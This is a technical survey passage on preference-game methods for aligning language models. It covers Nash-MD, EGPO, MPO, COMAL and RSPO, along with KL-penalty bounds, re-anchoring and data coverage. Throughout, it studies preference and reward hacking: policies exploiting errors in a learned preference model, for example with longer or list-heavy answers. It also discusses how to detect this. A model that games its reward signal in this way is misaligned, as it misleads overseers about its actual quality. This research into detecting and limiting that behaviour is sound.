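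INPO's error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, like Nash-MD's, provided log likelihood ratios stay bounded throughout training. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, object that nobody has verified this condition. The condition follows from the earlier Nash-MD argument when updates are exact and start from $\mu$, but it is not guaranteed for a neural network fitted to samples. The main INPO experiments ran for only three rounds, too few for a $1/T$ rate to be very informative.

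EGPO has the same target too, but takes each step twice. It first makes a trial update against the current policy, then returns to the starting point and makes the real update against the trial policy. Anticipating the opponent's move in this way prevents the two players from chasing each other in circles. Zhou and colleagues prove that the divergence from $\pi_\tau$ shrinks by a constant factor per step:

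$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\pi_T) \le (1-\eta\tau)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\pi_0).$$

This *linear convergence* is eventually much faster than $1/T$. But the theorem requires a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/(\tau + 2n + 1)$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. At $\tau = 0.008$, reducing the divergence from 62.5 nats to 1 could take about 3,600 steps with three responses and about a million with 1,000. The Nash-MD bound falls to 1 nat after 125,000 steps for any number of responses. The dependence on $n$ may come from the proof rather than the method. In small simulations with exact win rates, EGPO had its largest advantage over the alternatives at the weakest penalty tested, $\tau = 0.01$.

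Errors in the estimated win rates add a term of up to $4\sigma^2\log(3n)/\tau$, where $\sigma^2$ measures their random noise. With 1,000 responses and $\tau = 0.008$, keeping this term below 1 nat would take about 1,000 comparisons per response at every half-step. Learning the preferences from samples can take even more comparisons. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* shows that the number needed by standard iterative methods can grow exponentially with $1/\tau$, because updating the policy doesn't by itself explore enough responses. The paper therefore adds deliberate exploration.

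### A second anchor that leaves the first in place

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) studied the stability of self-play in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Their proof that self-play converges for neural-network policies requires a sufficiently strong penalty, and in their simulations self-play with a weak penalty sometimes moved away from the equilibrium during training. They therefore solve a sequence of games with two penalties, one for diverging from $\mu$ and one for diverging from the previous round's policy $\pi_k$. If the second penalty has strength $\tau'$, each round is an ordinary regularized game with penalty strength $\tau + \tau'$ and a geometric mixture of $\mu$ and $\pi_k$ as its reference.

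The moving anchor slows the policy down without changing its destination. At $\pi_\tau$ the second penalty has nothing left to restrain, so the sequence settles there. The original limit on likelihood ratios also holds in every exact round. If the log ratios to $\mu$ differ by at most $1/\tau$ before a round, then afterwards they differ by at most

$$\frac{\tau'}{\tau+\tau'}\cdot\frac1\tau + \frac{1}{\tau+\tau'} = \frac1\tau.$$

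When $\tau'$ is ten times $\tau$, as in one setting from the paper's simulations, the theorem guarantees that each exact round shrinks the divergence from $\pi_\tau$ by about 5%, so 85 rounds reduce it from 62.5 nats to 1. The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a running average of past weights as the second anchor instead of running separate rounds.

### Methods that replace the reference

Wang and colleagues aim instead for an equilibrium of the unregularized game. Their method, magnetic preference optimization (MPO), anchors the first game to $\mu$ and each later game only to the solution of the previous one. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same scheme, which comes from an older optimization technique called the proximal point method. Both papers prove that the sequence of solutions converges to such an equilibrium, though without a rate.

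To see why it makes progress, let $\pi_k$ be the solution of round $k$, with $\pi_0 = \mu$. The log-ratio identity for the regularized equilibrium, applied to this round, reads

$$\log\frac{\pi_k(y)}{\pi_{k-1}(y)} = \frac{P(y\succ\pi_k)-\tfrac12}{\tau} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k-1}).$$

Let $\nu$ be an unregularized equilibrium at a finite divergence from $\mu$, and average the identity over responses drawn from $\nu$. Since $\nu$ wins at least half its comparisons against any policy, the first term on the right can't be negative, and so

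$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi_{k-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi_k) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k-1}).$$

Each round therefore brings the policy closer to $\nu$ by at least as much as the policy moved. This works for any $\tau$, so the penalty never has to become weak.

Updating the reference between rounds has a computational benefit. A single game at $\tau = 0.008$ and 125 rounds at $\tau = 1$ both allow likelihood ratios up to $e^{125}$. Nash-MD's bound on the distance from the solution falls to 0.1 nats after 79 steps in each round, or about 9,900 steps across all 125. After a similar number of steps, the bound for the single game is still 12.5 nats. However, small errors in each round could add up.

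### How the original limit fades

The price appears when the identity is added up over $K$ rounds:

$$\log\frac{\pi_K(y)}{\mu(y)} = \frac1\tau\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(y\succ\pi_k) + \text{constant}.$$

Each win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the log ratios of two responses can now differ by up to $K/\tau$. The limits on the likelihood ratio against the original reference become

$$e^{-K/\tau} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_K(y)}{\mu(y)} \;\le\; e^{K/\tau}.$$

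The KL divergence from $\mu$ is at most $(K-\tfrac12)/\tau$, by the same averaging as for a single game. Both limits grow with every round, so neither bounds how far the policy can eventually move.

If one response beats all others with the same probability, and the others tie, $K$ rounds at strength $\tau$ have exactly the same result as one game at strength $\tau/K$. The table shows what happens at $\tau = 0.1$ to two flaws from earlier examples. The first involves a response with an initial reference probability of one in a million that no other response beats under $\hat P$. The second involves a response with an initial reference probability of 1%, which $\hat P$ wrongly prefers to the usual answer but correctly ranks below another response.

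| Rounds | Likelihood ratio at most | KL from $\mu$ at most (nats) | Flaw that nothing beats | Flaw that another response beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 5 | 0.015% | 29% |
| 2 | $5 \times 10^{8}$ | 15 | 2.2% | 21% |
| 3 | $10^{13}$ | 25 | 77% | 3.9% |
| 4 | $2 \times 10^{17}$ | 35 | 99.8% | 0.6% |
| 5 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | 45 | 99.999% | 0.08% |

In the third round, responses that exploit the first flaw come to dominate the policy's output. The probability of a truly better response would rise in the same way if it started at the same value, which is the argument for updating the reference. With a fixed reference at $\tau = 0.1$, the better response's probability would stay at 0.015% however long training continued.

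The second flaw nearly disappears, because the response that beats it keeps gaining share each round and ends up at about 70% of the policy. If the reference instead stays fixed while the penalty shrinks to zero, that response's share approaches 50%, so the two methods can lead to different equilibria of the same game.

A strong penalty in each round doesn't prevent the first outcome. At $\tau = 1$, the probability of a flaw that nothing beats rises from one in a million to 55% after 28 rounds. No single round moves the policy by more than about 0.03 nats, but by the end it is 6.9 nats from $\mu$. A developer who monitors only the divergence from the current reference would see nothing unusual, so developers also need to track the divergence from the original reference.

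### The case against a fixed reference

Wang and colleagues object that the penalty moves the equilibrium away from true human preferences. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues emphasize that, with a fixed reference, the policy is no longer guaranteed a win rate of at least one half against every rival. They call this guarantee *robust alignment*. In a test where preferences among three responses form a cycle, the exact equilibrium gives the responses in the ratio 4:3:4. COMAL reached this equilibrium, INPO settled at a different point, and iterative DPO kept jumping between policies that almost always gave one response.

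Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, go further and remove the penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They say this penalty unavoidably introduces bias. Their algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights, updates the policy from its own win rates and uses $\mu$, if at all, only as the starting policy. They prove linear convergence to an unregularized equilibrium after an initial phase. If there are several equilibria, the starting policy still determines which one the algorithm reaches.

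Their proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every possible response a positive probability, and COMAL's theorem assumes the same for every response that the starting policy can produce. This is implausible for language models, because most possible texts are garbled, and a garbled answer that loses to an equilibrium policy more than half the time has zero probability in every equilibrium. In the example with the second flaw, re-anchoring converges even though the assumption fails, but these theorems don't cover that case.

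| Method | Anchor | Target | Proven convergence with exact updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | $\mu$ | $\pi_\tau$ | KL at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ |
| INPO | $\mu$ | $\pi_\tau$ | Proportional to $1/T$ |
| EGPO | $\mu$ | $\pi_\tau$ | Constant factor per step |
| Proximal-point Nash learning | $\mu$ and the last policy | $\pi_\tau$ | Constant factor per round |
| MPO, COMAL | The last solution | Unregularized equilibrium | In the limit, no overall rate |
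| Optimistic multiplicative weights | None | Unregularized equilibrium | Constant factor per step after an initial phase |

Experiments on language models give some support to moving the reference. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for safety over three rounds. GPT-4o preferred its answers to those of the supervised model 52% of the time after the first round, 70% after the second and 80% after the third, with ties counted separately. Its scores from a separately trained harmfulness model also improved steadily. Since neither judge was the preference model used in training, these gains were probably real. A version with a fixed reference did significantly worse. But three rounds allow about as much movement as one game with a third of the penalty. Unless the fixed version also had a weaker penalty, it may have done worse only because it had less freedom to change.

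The practical version of MPO also departs from its theory. It replaces the opponent and the reference together at set intervals, so the model trains against a fixed copy of itself in between. If training converged within each interval, the result would be the best response to the previous policy. Repeating that step is mirror descent, which the same paper criticizes for circling the equilibrium when preferences are cyclic. The limit $e^{K/\tau}$ would still apply, but the convergence theorem would not.

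In the COMAL experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for up to 42 iterations, and the reference policy was replaced about a third of the way through. Its best version won 51.3% of comparisons with the best version from INPO, a margin within the sampling error for 805 prompts. COMAL kept improving for longer than INPO, but the same preference model supplied the training labels and judged the results. Better answers and preference hacking would both be expected to improve results under $\hat P$, so this test cannot distinguish between them.

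### What each choice assumes about the preference model

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues write that the KL terms are there for training stability. If so, the bias toward $\mu$ is an unwanted side effect, and removing it is a clear gain. But Munos and colleagues introduced the penalty partly because the preference model may be more accurate near $\mu$, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues say that staying close to the reference can mitigate reward hacking to some extent. For that purpose, the bias toward $\mu$ provides the protection. Re-anchoring removes both the bias and the limit on exploiting preference-model errors, because both come from the same KL term.

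A fixed reference doesn't necessarily mean that researchers doubt the preference model. Zhou and colleagues keep the reference fixed even though they treat the preference function as the ground truth, which an algorithm could query by asking human annotators. If people answered every query, the errors would mostly be random noise, and the policy would have no learned model to exploit. Apart from people's own mistakes, it would then be reasonable to follow their preferences far from $\mu$. In the experiments, however, a fine-tuned Gemma model replaced the annotators, and such a model can have consistent errors that training exploits and amplifies.

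A moving reference is easier to defend if the preference model is updated too. Munos and colleagues note that developers can keep a preference model between rounds and add new comparisons to it. If people judge responses from each new reference and the model learns from those judgments, the accuracy argument supports staying near the new reference. In their experiments, MPO and COMAL collected new responses in each round but judged them all with the same frozen preference model. Even with new human comparisons, the penalty would no longer serve its other purpose of keeping the policy near one already known to be safe.

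## What do experiments show about the KL penalty and preference hacking?

The bounds derived so far describe exact equilibria, and most are very loose at the penalties that developers use. Experiments can show whether trained models exploit errors in $\hat P$ and how much the strength of the penalty matters. To detect preference hacking, researchers need two scores for the same policy, one from $\hat P$ and one from human readers or a stand-in for them. If the first keeps rising while the second stalls or falls, the policy is probably learning to exploit errors in $\hat P$. All the experiments below use another automated scorer as the stand-in, usually a larger language model.

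### A best response that lost

Munos and colleagues tested several versions of the preference game on summaries of Reddit posts. Their reference policy was a T5X-L model fine-tuned on example summaries. They trained a larger model, T5X-XL with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons to serve as the preference model $\hat P$. For an RLHF baseline, they trained a reward model of the same size on the same comparisons. Its test accuracy was 76%, close to the 78% of $\hat P$. They trained the policies for 10,000 steps, then used PaLM 2 Large to judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies.

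The policy trained as a best response to the reference won 94% of its comparisons with the starting model, but it lost 79% of those with the self-play policy and 85% of those with the RLHF policy. (The paper's discussion gives the 94% as a score against self-play, but its tables show the opponent was the starting model.) Munos and colleagues suspect preference hacking, in which the policy overfits to the one opponent it trained against. They also scored the policies with $\hat P$ itself, and those scores can be used to check this explanation.

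| Comparison | Score under $\hat P$ | Score from PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best response against starting model | 93% | 94% |
| Self-play against starting model | 98% | 98% |
| Self-play against best response | 92% | 79% |
| RLHF against best response | 83% | 85% |
| Self-play against RLHF | 74% | 49% |
| Nash-MD (one-eighth weight on $\mu$) against RLHF | 77% | 60% |

A policy that hacks the preference model should score higher under $\hat P$ than under an independent judge, but the best response doesn't. Its score against RLHF is about as low under $\hat P$ as under PaLM 2, and its score against self-play is even lower under $\hat P$. It also scores five points below self-play against the starting model, its only training opponent. At $\tau = 0.008$, each nat of divergence from $\mu$ lowers the regularized objective by 0.8 points, so the best response would have to stay six nats closer to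 $\mu$ than self-play to make up the shortfall. More likely, training never got near the true best response. One possible cause is that a policy that already beats a weak opponent nearly every time gets almost the same score for all its samples, and so learns little from them.

The paper labels the scores under $\hat P$ as including the KL terms, but they can't include the full penalty. At $\tau = 0.008$, the highest possible payoff against the reference is about $1 - \tau\log(1/\tau)$, or 96%, yet self-play scores 98%. The figures are probably plain win rates or close to them. If they did include the penalty, the case for poor optimization would be stronger, since no policy can score higher than an exact best response on that payoff.

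The comparison of self-play with RLHF shows something more like hacking. Self-play wins 74% of comparisons when $\hat P$ is the judge, but only about half when PaLM 2 is. Only the self-play policy was trained on $\hat P$, so it has probably learned features that $\hat P$ rewards and PaLM 2 does not. Some of these may be harmless matters of taste. Both policies still beat the starting model almost every time, so nothing like a collapse occurred.

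Munos and colleagues varied the opponent much more than the penalty. As the weight of $\mu$ in the Nash-MD opponent rose from zero to one half, the win rate against RLHF stayed between 49% and 60% with no clear trend. It fell to 28% at a weight of three quarters and to 15% for the best response, where the weight is one. They trained all these policies with $\tau = 0.008$. They also tried three other values of $\tau$ but didn't compare the resulting policies, so their results can't show how hacking depends on $\tau$.

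The comparison with RLHF has further problems. Rewards and win rates have different scales, and Munos and colleagues did not match the policies' KL divergences from the reference. They used the same settings for all the game methods without much tuning, and they say they did not aim to show that one method was superior. The judge, PaLM 2, is also not fully independent, because it received word for word the same instructions that were used to make T5X-XL a preference model before training on human data.

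### Longer answers and more lists

Gupta and colleagues studied preference hacking directly, using summarization and helpful dialogue tasks. For summarization, they trained a 770-million-parameter T5 policy against 3-billion-parameter reward and preference models. For dialogue, they used data from Anthropic, and the policy and the reward and preference models were all PaLM-based, with 8 billion parameters each. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order.

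Gupta and colleagues compared their two *pessimistic* methods, P3O and PRPO, with three others. The pessimistic methods assume the worst about comparisons that the data leave uncertain. P3O uses a preference model and PRPO a reward model, and both ran with a KL coefficient of 0.00001, practically no penalty. Of the other three, DPO and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, represented standard RLHF. The third, Munos and colleagues' Nash-EMA, plays the preference game against an opponent built from a running average of the policy's past weights. For each of these three, Gupta and colleagues tried several KL coefficients, spaced by factors of ten, and kept the one whose results the judge preferred.

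On summarization, REINFORCE gave the clearest example of a penalty that was too weak. With coefficients of 0.01 and 0.001, the policy's estimated win rate over the reference stayed near 100% under its own reward model, while its win rate as judged by Gemini fell steadily. REINFORCE did best at 0.1 and DPO at 1.0, though DPO still got worse with long training. A stronger penalty reduced hacking in the scalar-reward methods, but no setting matched the pessimistic methods, and the best REINFORCE and Nash-EMA runs leveled off below them.

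The policies also differed in length and formatting. On the dialogue task, answers from REINFORCE and Nash-EMA were about 40–50% longer than those from the pessimistic methods. REINFORCE formatted nearly all its answers as lists and Nash-EMA more than half, both well above the share in the human data. On summarization, DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote much longer summaries than the ones people preferred in the data, while P3O and PRPO ended up near the average length of those preferred summaries.

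Whether this counts as hacking depends on what readers want. On the dialogue task, Gemini judged the same answers under two sets of instructions. Nash-EMA beat both pessimistic methods when Gemini was told only to pick the more helpful answer, but lost to both by a wide margin when the instructions asked for answers that were helpful "but not overly verbose". Under the first instructions, Gemini seems to favor long, list-heavy answers, as $\hat P$ does, in which case it can't detect that kind of hacking.

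For summaries, the instructions described the judge as a rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries", which puts methods that write longer summaries at a disadvantage. In one sample, which Gupta and colleagues say they cherry-picked, the post is by a jogger whose pelvis and knees have hurt since having a baby. P3O's 22-word summary leaves out the baby, while Nash-EMA's 61-word summary includes it. The longer summary repeats itself, but anyone giving medical advice would want to know about the birth. People might well prefer the longer summary, but nobody asked them to compare the two.

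A judge with the same biases as $\hat P$ can also lead developers to choose too weak a penalty. With Gemini as the judge, the best coefficients for REINFORCE and Nash-EMA on the dialogue task were 0.001 or lower. In the game, a penalty that weak can't limit the effect of even a slight bias in $\hat P$, as the earlier near-tie example showed. The abundance of lists is therefore weak evidence of what a moderately regularized game would produce.

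All the dialogue answers were also short, because generation stopped at 128 tokens. With more room, the differences in length could have been larger.

### KL divergence as a gauge of hacking

Gupta and colleagues report that on summarization, REINFORCE inflated the length of its summaries, while the pessimistic methods P3O and PRPO did not. Yet REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference in KL divergence. They conclude that the P3O and PRPO policies had moved far from the reference in ways that improved quality instead of adding length. This result counts against treating a large KL divergence from the reference as a warning sign, as developers often do.

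But the paper is inconsistent here. According to the caption to its plot of KL divergences, the pessimistic methods had consistently lower divergences than the RLHF methods. The main text's statement about REINFORCE may be more accurate because it is more specific and refers only to the summarization plot, but the inconsistency makes the result weak evidence.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO training without a KL penalty led to reward hacking with an ordinary learned reward but not with a pessimistic one. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward was good despite diverging far from the reference policy, so a strong KL penalty would have ruled it out.

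KL divergence is also a poor gauge of preference hacking in theory. A policy can collapse onto a common style at a divergence of only a few nats, while choosing better content for a summary may require changing the probabilities of dozens of words, which can add up to a much larger divergence.

### Changing the penalty in self-play

Gupta and colleagues varied only the strength of the penalty, while Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, also varied its form. They took self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which has no penalty for leaving the original reference, and added one to its loss. In each round, the current policy wrote five responses per prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. Most experiments started from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The main measure was the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark on which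 a language model judges answers.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 |
| SPPO without a penalty, round 3 | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |
| RSPO with a penalty, round 3 | 35.4% | 38.3% | 2,286 |

The penalty slowed improvement in the first round, leaving RSPO 1.6 points behind SPPO on length-controlled win rate. RSPO was one point ahead after the second round and seven ahead after the third. More training without a penalty didn't close the gap, since SPPO began to decline after its third round and its best result in nine rounds was 29.2%. With other starting models, the best penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 38.8% to 43.7% for LLaMA-8B and from 50.5% to 51.8% for Gemma-2B.

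Over-optimization would produce this timing. The penalty hurts performance slightly while the policy is still close to the reference, and helps once the policy has moved far enough away that PairRM is less reliable. But Tang and colleagues propose over-optimization only as a hypothesis, and a fall on AlpacaEval could also come from unstable training, which a penalty would reduce too. PairRM scores from the same rounds would help distinguish the two explanations, because over-optimization should keep those scores high, while instability might lower them.

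The RSPO result in the table comes from combining KL penalties in both directions, with a weight of 0.5 on the usual $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ and 0.1 on $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$. These weights multiply terms in a different loss, so they are not values of $\tau$. The usual penalty alone did almost as well, with a length-controlled win rate of 34.2%. A chi-squared penalty, which has better theoretical guarantees, reached only 30.0%. The tuning seems to have used the same benchmark as the final results, which would favor the methods with a penalty to tune.

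Strengthening the usual KL penalty made responses longer, even though the starting model wrote shorter ones. Strengthening a penalty on the KL divergence in the opposite direction made them shorter and lowered the raw win rate. In the exact game, a strong enough penalty must return the average length to the reference policy's, but length could still rise with the penalty over part of the range, much as the share of a flaw rose with $\tau$ in the earlier example where another response exposed it. Alternatively, the trained policies may have been far from equilibrium. Either way, developers can't assume that raising the coefficient will make responses shorter.

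The usual penalty also made responses more varied. Tang and colleagues measured this with self-BLEU, which is higher when a model's responses to the same prompt are more alike. After three rounds, self-BLEU was 0.758 without a penalty and 0.691 with one. They think the penalty preserves several of the kinds of answer that the reference policy gives, whereas unregularized self-play tends to converge on one.

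These experiments are a weak test of the game's ability to handle cyclic preferences. In a separate experiment with PairRM, Ahmed and colleagues found cycles in only 1.4% of triples of real model outputs. The closest Bradley–Terry model differed from PairRM's preferences by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Since these preferences are so close to a ranking, the benefits in RSPO probably come more from the penalty and bounded win rates than from handling cycles.

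### Ablations from 2026

Ahmed and colleagues varied $\tau$ from 0.001 to 0.1 in a setting where they could control the errors. A language model wrote eight continuations for each of 8,000 opening sentences from film reviews. Three simulated groups of annotators, one favoring detail, one brevity and one balance, supplied the preferences. One policy was the solution to the ordinary regularized game for the average of the three groups' preferences. A second, more cautious policy allowed for errors in that average. They then altered the preferences in 600 random ways and counted how often the cautious policy was preferred.

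At $\tau = 0.05$, the cautious policy won under more than 97% of the disturbed preferences, unless the disturbance was very large. Its advantage was smaller at both ends of the range of $\tau$. The paper's explanation is that the ordinary policy is almost deterministic when $\tau$ is very small, and both policies are nearly uniform when it is large. The result at large $\tau$ fits the theory, in which errors in $\hat P$ have little effect when the penalty is strong.

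The 97% result is weaker than it sounds because it includes every disturbance under which the cautious policy won at least half its comparisons, whether it won 50.1% or 90%. The setting also excludes the main danger, that training will find a rare flawed response. With eight candidates and a nearly uniform reference, no response is rare, and a policy can move at most about 2.1 nats from the reference.

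In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize posts, with PairRM as the preference model. They tested two versions of a cautious policy, one allowing for small errors and one for larger ones. Three language models not used in training judged each version against Nash-MD on 1,000 posts. The cautious policy won 58–73% of comparisons in five of the six pairings of judge and version, and 49% in the sixth.

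Which version did better depended on the judge. Allowing for larger errors raised the win rate from 49% to 73% with Nemotron-3 as the judge but lowered it from 71% to 63% with DeepSeek-R1. The choice of judge can therefore matter as much as the choice of method, so results from any single judge are hard to trust, including the PaLM 2 and Gemini results above.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, applied the preference game to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each update pulls the new policy partly toward the original reference $\mu$ and partly toward the previous policy. In an experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5, they varied how the pull was divided between the two. Weakening the pull of $\mu$ strengthens the pull of the previous policy by the same amount, so this is not quite a sweep of $\tau$.

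Splitting the weight evenly between the two anchors did best overall. On ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences between images, the average score was 0.69 with all the weight on the original reference, 0.89 with half and 0.81 with one ninth. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy needs both anchors, and they describe the original reference as protection against reward hacking.

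The test can't confirm that the KL penalty limits preference hacking, because the same five automatic scorers, including ImageReward, ranked the images to create the training preferences and evaluated the results. A policy that exploited the scorers' errors would get high scores, so a drop in scores is more likely to come from poor optimization than from preference hacking.

The individual scores do show one possible problem. As the weight on the reference fell from one half to one ninth, the aesthetic score rose slightly, from 5.88 to 5.90, while the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 34.6 to 34.1. With less weight on the original reference, the model may have produced prettier images that followed their prompts less accurately. The differences are small, and human viewers would need to judge whether the images were worse.

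### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies $\tau$ in a preference game and scores the same policies under both $\hat P$ and human judgment. Gupta and colleagues come closest. They sweep KL coefficients for Nash-EMA and compare training scores with a judge's, but the judge was Gemini rather than people, and its assessment of Nash-EMA depended on a phrase in its instructions. The claim that a KL penalty reduces preference hacking in these games therefore rests on theory, on results from scalar-reward RLHF, and on benchmark gains like those in RSPO.

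A useful test would need closely spaced values of $\tau$, because a sweep in factors of ten could skip over an abrupt change like the one in the earlier example with a single flawed response. The test would also have to run until the policies stopped changing, since a weak penalty can look safe only because training ended early. Along with win rates, researchers should report the divergence from $\mu$ and how often responses contain specific features, such as lists.

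If human approval peaked at some $\tau$ while the score under $\hat P$ kept rising as the penalty weakened, the gap between the two would measure preference hacking, and the peak would show how strong a penalty the task needs. If both scores fell as the penalty weakened, the problem would lie in the training algorithm. If both kept rising, $\hat P$ would be accurate enough, at least in the region that training had reached, that the penalty would mostly limit improvement.

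Human ratings are expensive, but this experiment would need relatively few. Distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 800 comparisons. Comparing each of six values of $\tau$ with the reference policy would take about 4,800, roughly 5% of the number Munos and colleagues used to train their preference model.

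## When do the data cover what the anchored policy can reach, and what can be added when they do not?

No dataset contains every pair of responses that a preference game can produce, so the fitted model $\hat P$ has to extrapolate to many of them. A game needs broader data than scalar-reward RLHF because a policy is an equilibrium only if no rival policy beats it, and rivals may give responses that the policy never gives.

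### Coverage against every rival

Suppose the data show that A beats B but contain no comparisons with C. "Always A" is the equilibrium of the unregularized game if A also beats C, but not if A loses to C, and more comparisons between A and B can't settle which is true. Theorists therefore ask for *unilateral coverage*, which means that the data must represent pairs in which one response comes from the equilibrium policy and the other from any policy at all. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Qiwen Cui and Simon Du that learning an equilibrium from fixed data requires this condition in general.

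The earlier example with invented citations shows how rarely the data can include the comparison that matters. The reference policy $\mu$ gives the flawed response $h$ 1% of the time and the response $g$ that exposes it another 1%, so only 2 in 10,000 comparisons sampled from $\mu$ are between $h$ and $g$. At $\tau = 0.02$, the equilibrium gives $h$ 9% of the time and $g$ 44%, so about 8% of the pairs drawn from it compare the two, 400 times the share in the data. Even 100,000 comparisons for that one prompt would include only about 20 of the pair that decides the outcome.

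*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) argues that unilateral coverage is circular because nobody can check it without knowing the equilibrium. A companion paper, *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026), replaces the equilibrium with the reference policy $\mu$ in this condition, so the data must cover pairs with one response from $\mu$ and the other from any policy. Developers know $\mu$, so they can estimate how well their data meet the condition.

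### What the reference policy supplies

If the comparisons come from $\mu$, the KL penalty guarantees some coverage. Let $\epsilon_\mu$ be the root-mean-square error of $\hat P$ over pairs drawn from $\mu$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the regularized equilibrium under $\hat P$, and let $\pi^\dagger$ be the policy that maximizes its win rate against $\hat\pi$ under the true preferences $P^*$, minus its own KL penalty. Each policy is proportional to $\mu$ times the exponential of a win rate divided by $\tau$, so neither makes any response more than $e^{1/\tau}$ times as likely as $\mu$ does. A pair with one response from each policy is therefore at most $e^{2/\tau}$ times as likely as it was in the data, and the root-mean-square error over such pairs is at most $e^{1/\tau}\epsilon_\mu$.

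Under $\hat P$, the policy $\hat\pi$ gets a payoff of at least $\tfrac12$ against $\pi^\dagger$. Replacing $\hat P$ with $P^*$ lowers that payoff by no more than the average error, and every other rival is weaker than $\pi^\dagger$. Hence, for every rival $\pi$,

$$P^*_\tau(\hat\pi \succ \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - e^{1/\tau}\epsilon_\mu.$$

When the error was at most $\varepsilon$ on every pair, the loss was only $\varepsilon$. The factor $e^{1/\tau}$ appears here because only the average error is known. At $\tau = 1$ and $\epsilon_\mu = 0.05$, the guaranteed payoff is 0.36. At $\tau = 0.1$, the guaranteed payoff is above zero only if $\epsilon_\mu$ is below 0.00002.

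### Using the fitted model as it is

Methods that learn from fixed data usually add *pessimism*, marking down whatever the data leave uncertain. Methods that collect data as they learn usually add *optimism*, favoring uncertain options in order to learn about them. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that a KL-regularized learner can do without either. Such a *greedy* learner fits $\hat P$ and computes the regularized equilibrium as if $\hat P$ were correct.

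Wu and colleagues prove that greedy learning from a fixed dataset comes within $s$ of the game's value against every rival, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of comparisons is at least

$$\frac{8}{\tau}\left(e^{2/\tau} + \frac{4}{\tau^2}\,e^{8/\tau}\right)\frac{C_0 \log(N/\delta)}{s}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidate preference models. $C_0$ measures how well the data cover pairs from $\mu$, and equals 1 if $\mu$ generated the data. The theorem assumes that the true preferences are among the candidates.

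This result has $s$ in the denominator, where older results had $s^2$. The penalty makes this possible by giving the payoff a curved peak. A small error in $\hat P$ moves the policy by a proportional amount, and near the peak the loss is proportional to the square of that movement.

The theorem's constant offsets much of this gain. At $\tau = 1$, the theorem requires about 9.5 million $\times \log(N/\delta)$ comparisons for a shortfall of 0.01. The cruder inequality derived above requires about 74,000 $\times \log(N/\delta)$, up to a small constant from the estimation step. The theorem requires fewer comparisons only once the shortfall is down to around 0.0001.

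The other results rest on different assumptions, which give a milder dependence on $\tau$. In this table, Wu and colleagues' factor for offline learning multiplies the number of comparisons needed, and the other factors multiply the shortfall.

| Result | Factor | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.008$ | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, online | $e^{1/\tau}$ | 2.7 | 22,000 | $2\times10^{54}$ | New comparisons can surprise the model only so often |
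| Wu and colleagues, offline | $\frac8\tau\big(e^{2/\tau}+\frac{4}{\tau^2}e^{8/\tau}\big)$ | 95,000 | $2\times10^{39}$ | $10^{442}$ | Data cover $\mu$ |
| Zhang and colleagues, offline | $\frac1\tau+\frac1{\tau^3}$ | 2 | 1,010 | 2 million | Unilateral coverage |
| Lee and colleagues, online | $\frac1\tau$ | 1 | 10 | 125 | Bilinear preferences in known features |

The online factor $e^{1/\tau}$ probably understates the dependence on $\tau$, because the proof sketch drops some terms that contain $\tau$. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with six possible responses, greedy learning had a slightly larger cumulative shortfall than optimistic methods. These simulations tested the easiest case, because they used $\tau = 1$, where no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it is under $\mu$.

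In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the shortfall after $n$ comparisons is proportional to $(1/\tau + 1/\tau^3)\,C_{\text{uni}}/n$. This bound has no exponential, but the coefficient $C_{\text{uni}}$ for unilateral coverage can be just as large, so the guarantee still needs many comparisons when responses are rare. If $\hat P$ has a separate parameter for each pair and the data come from $\mu$, a response that $\mu$ gives once in a million, and that the equilibrium rarely gives, makes $C_{\text{uni}}$ at least about half a million. For the exact 50-token summary with a probability of $10^{-26}$, it would be at least $5 \times 10^{25}$.

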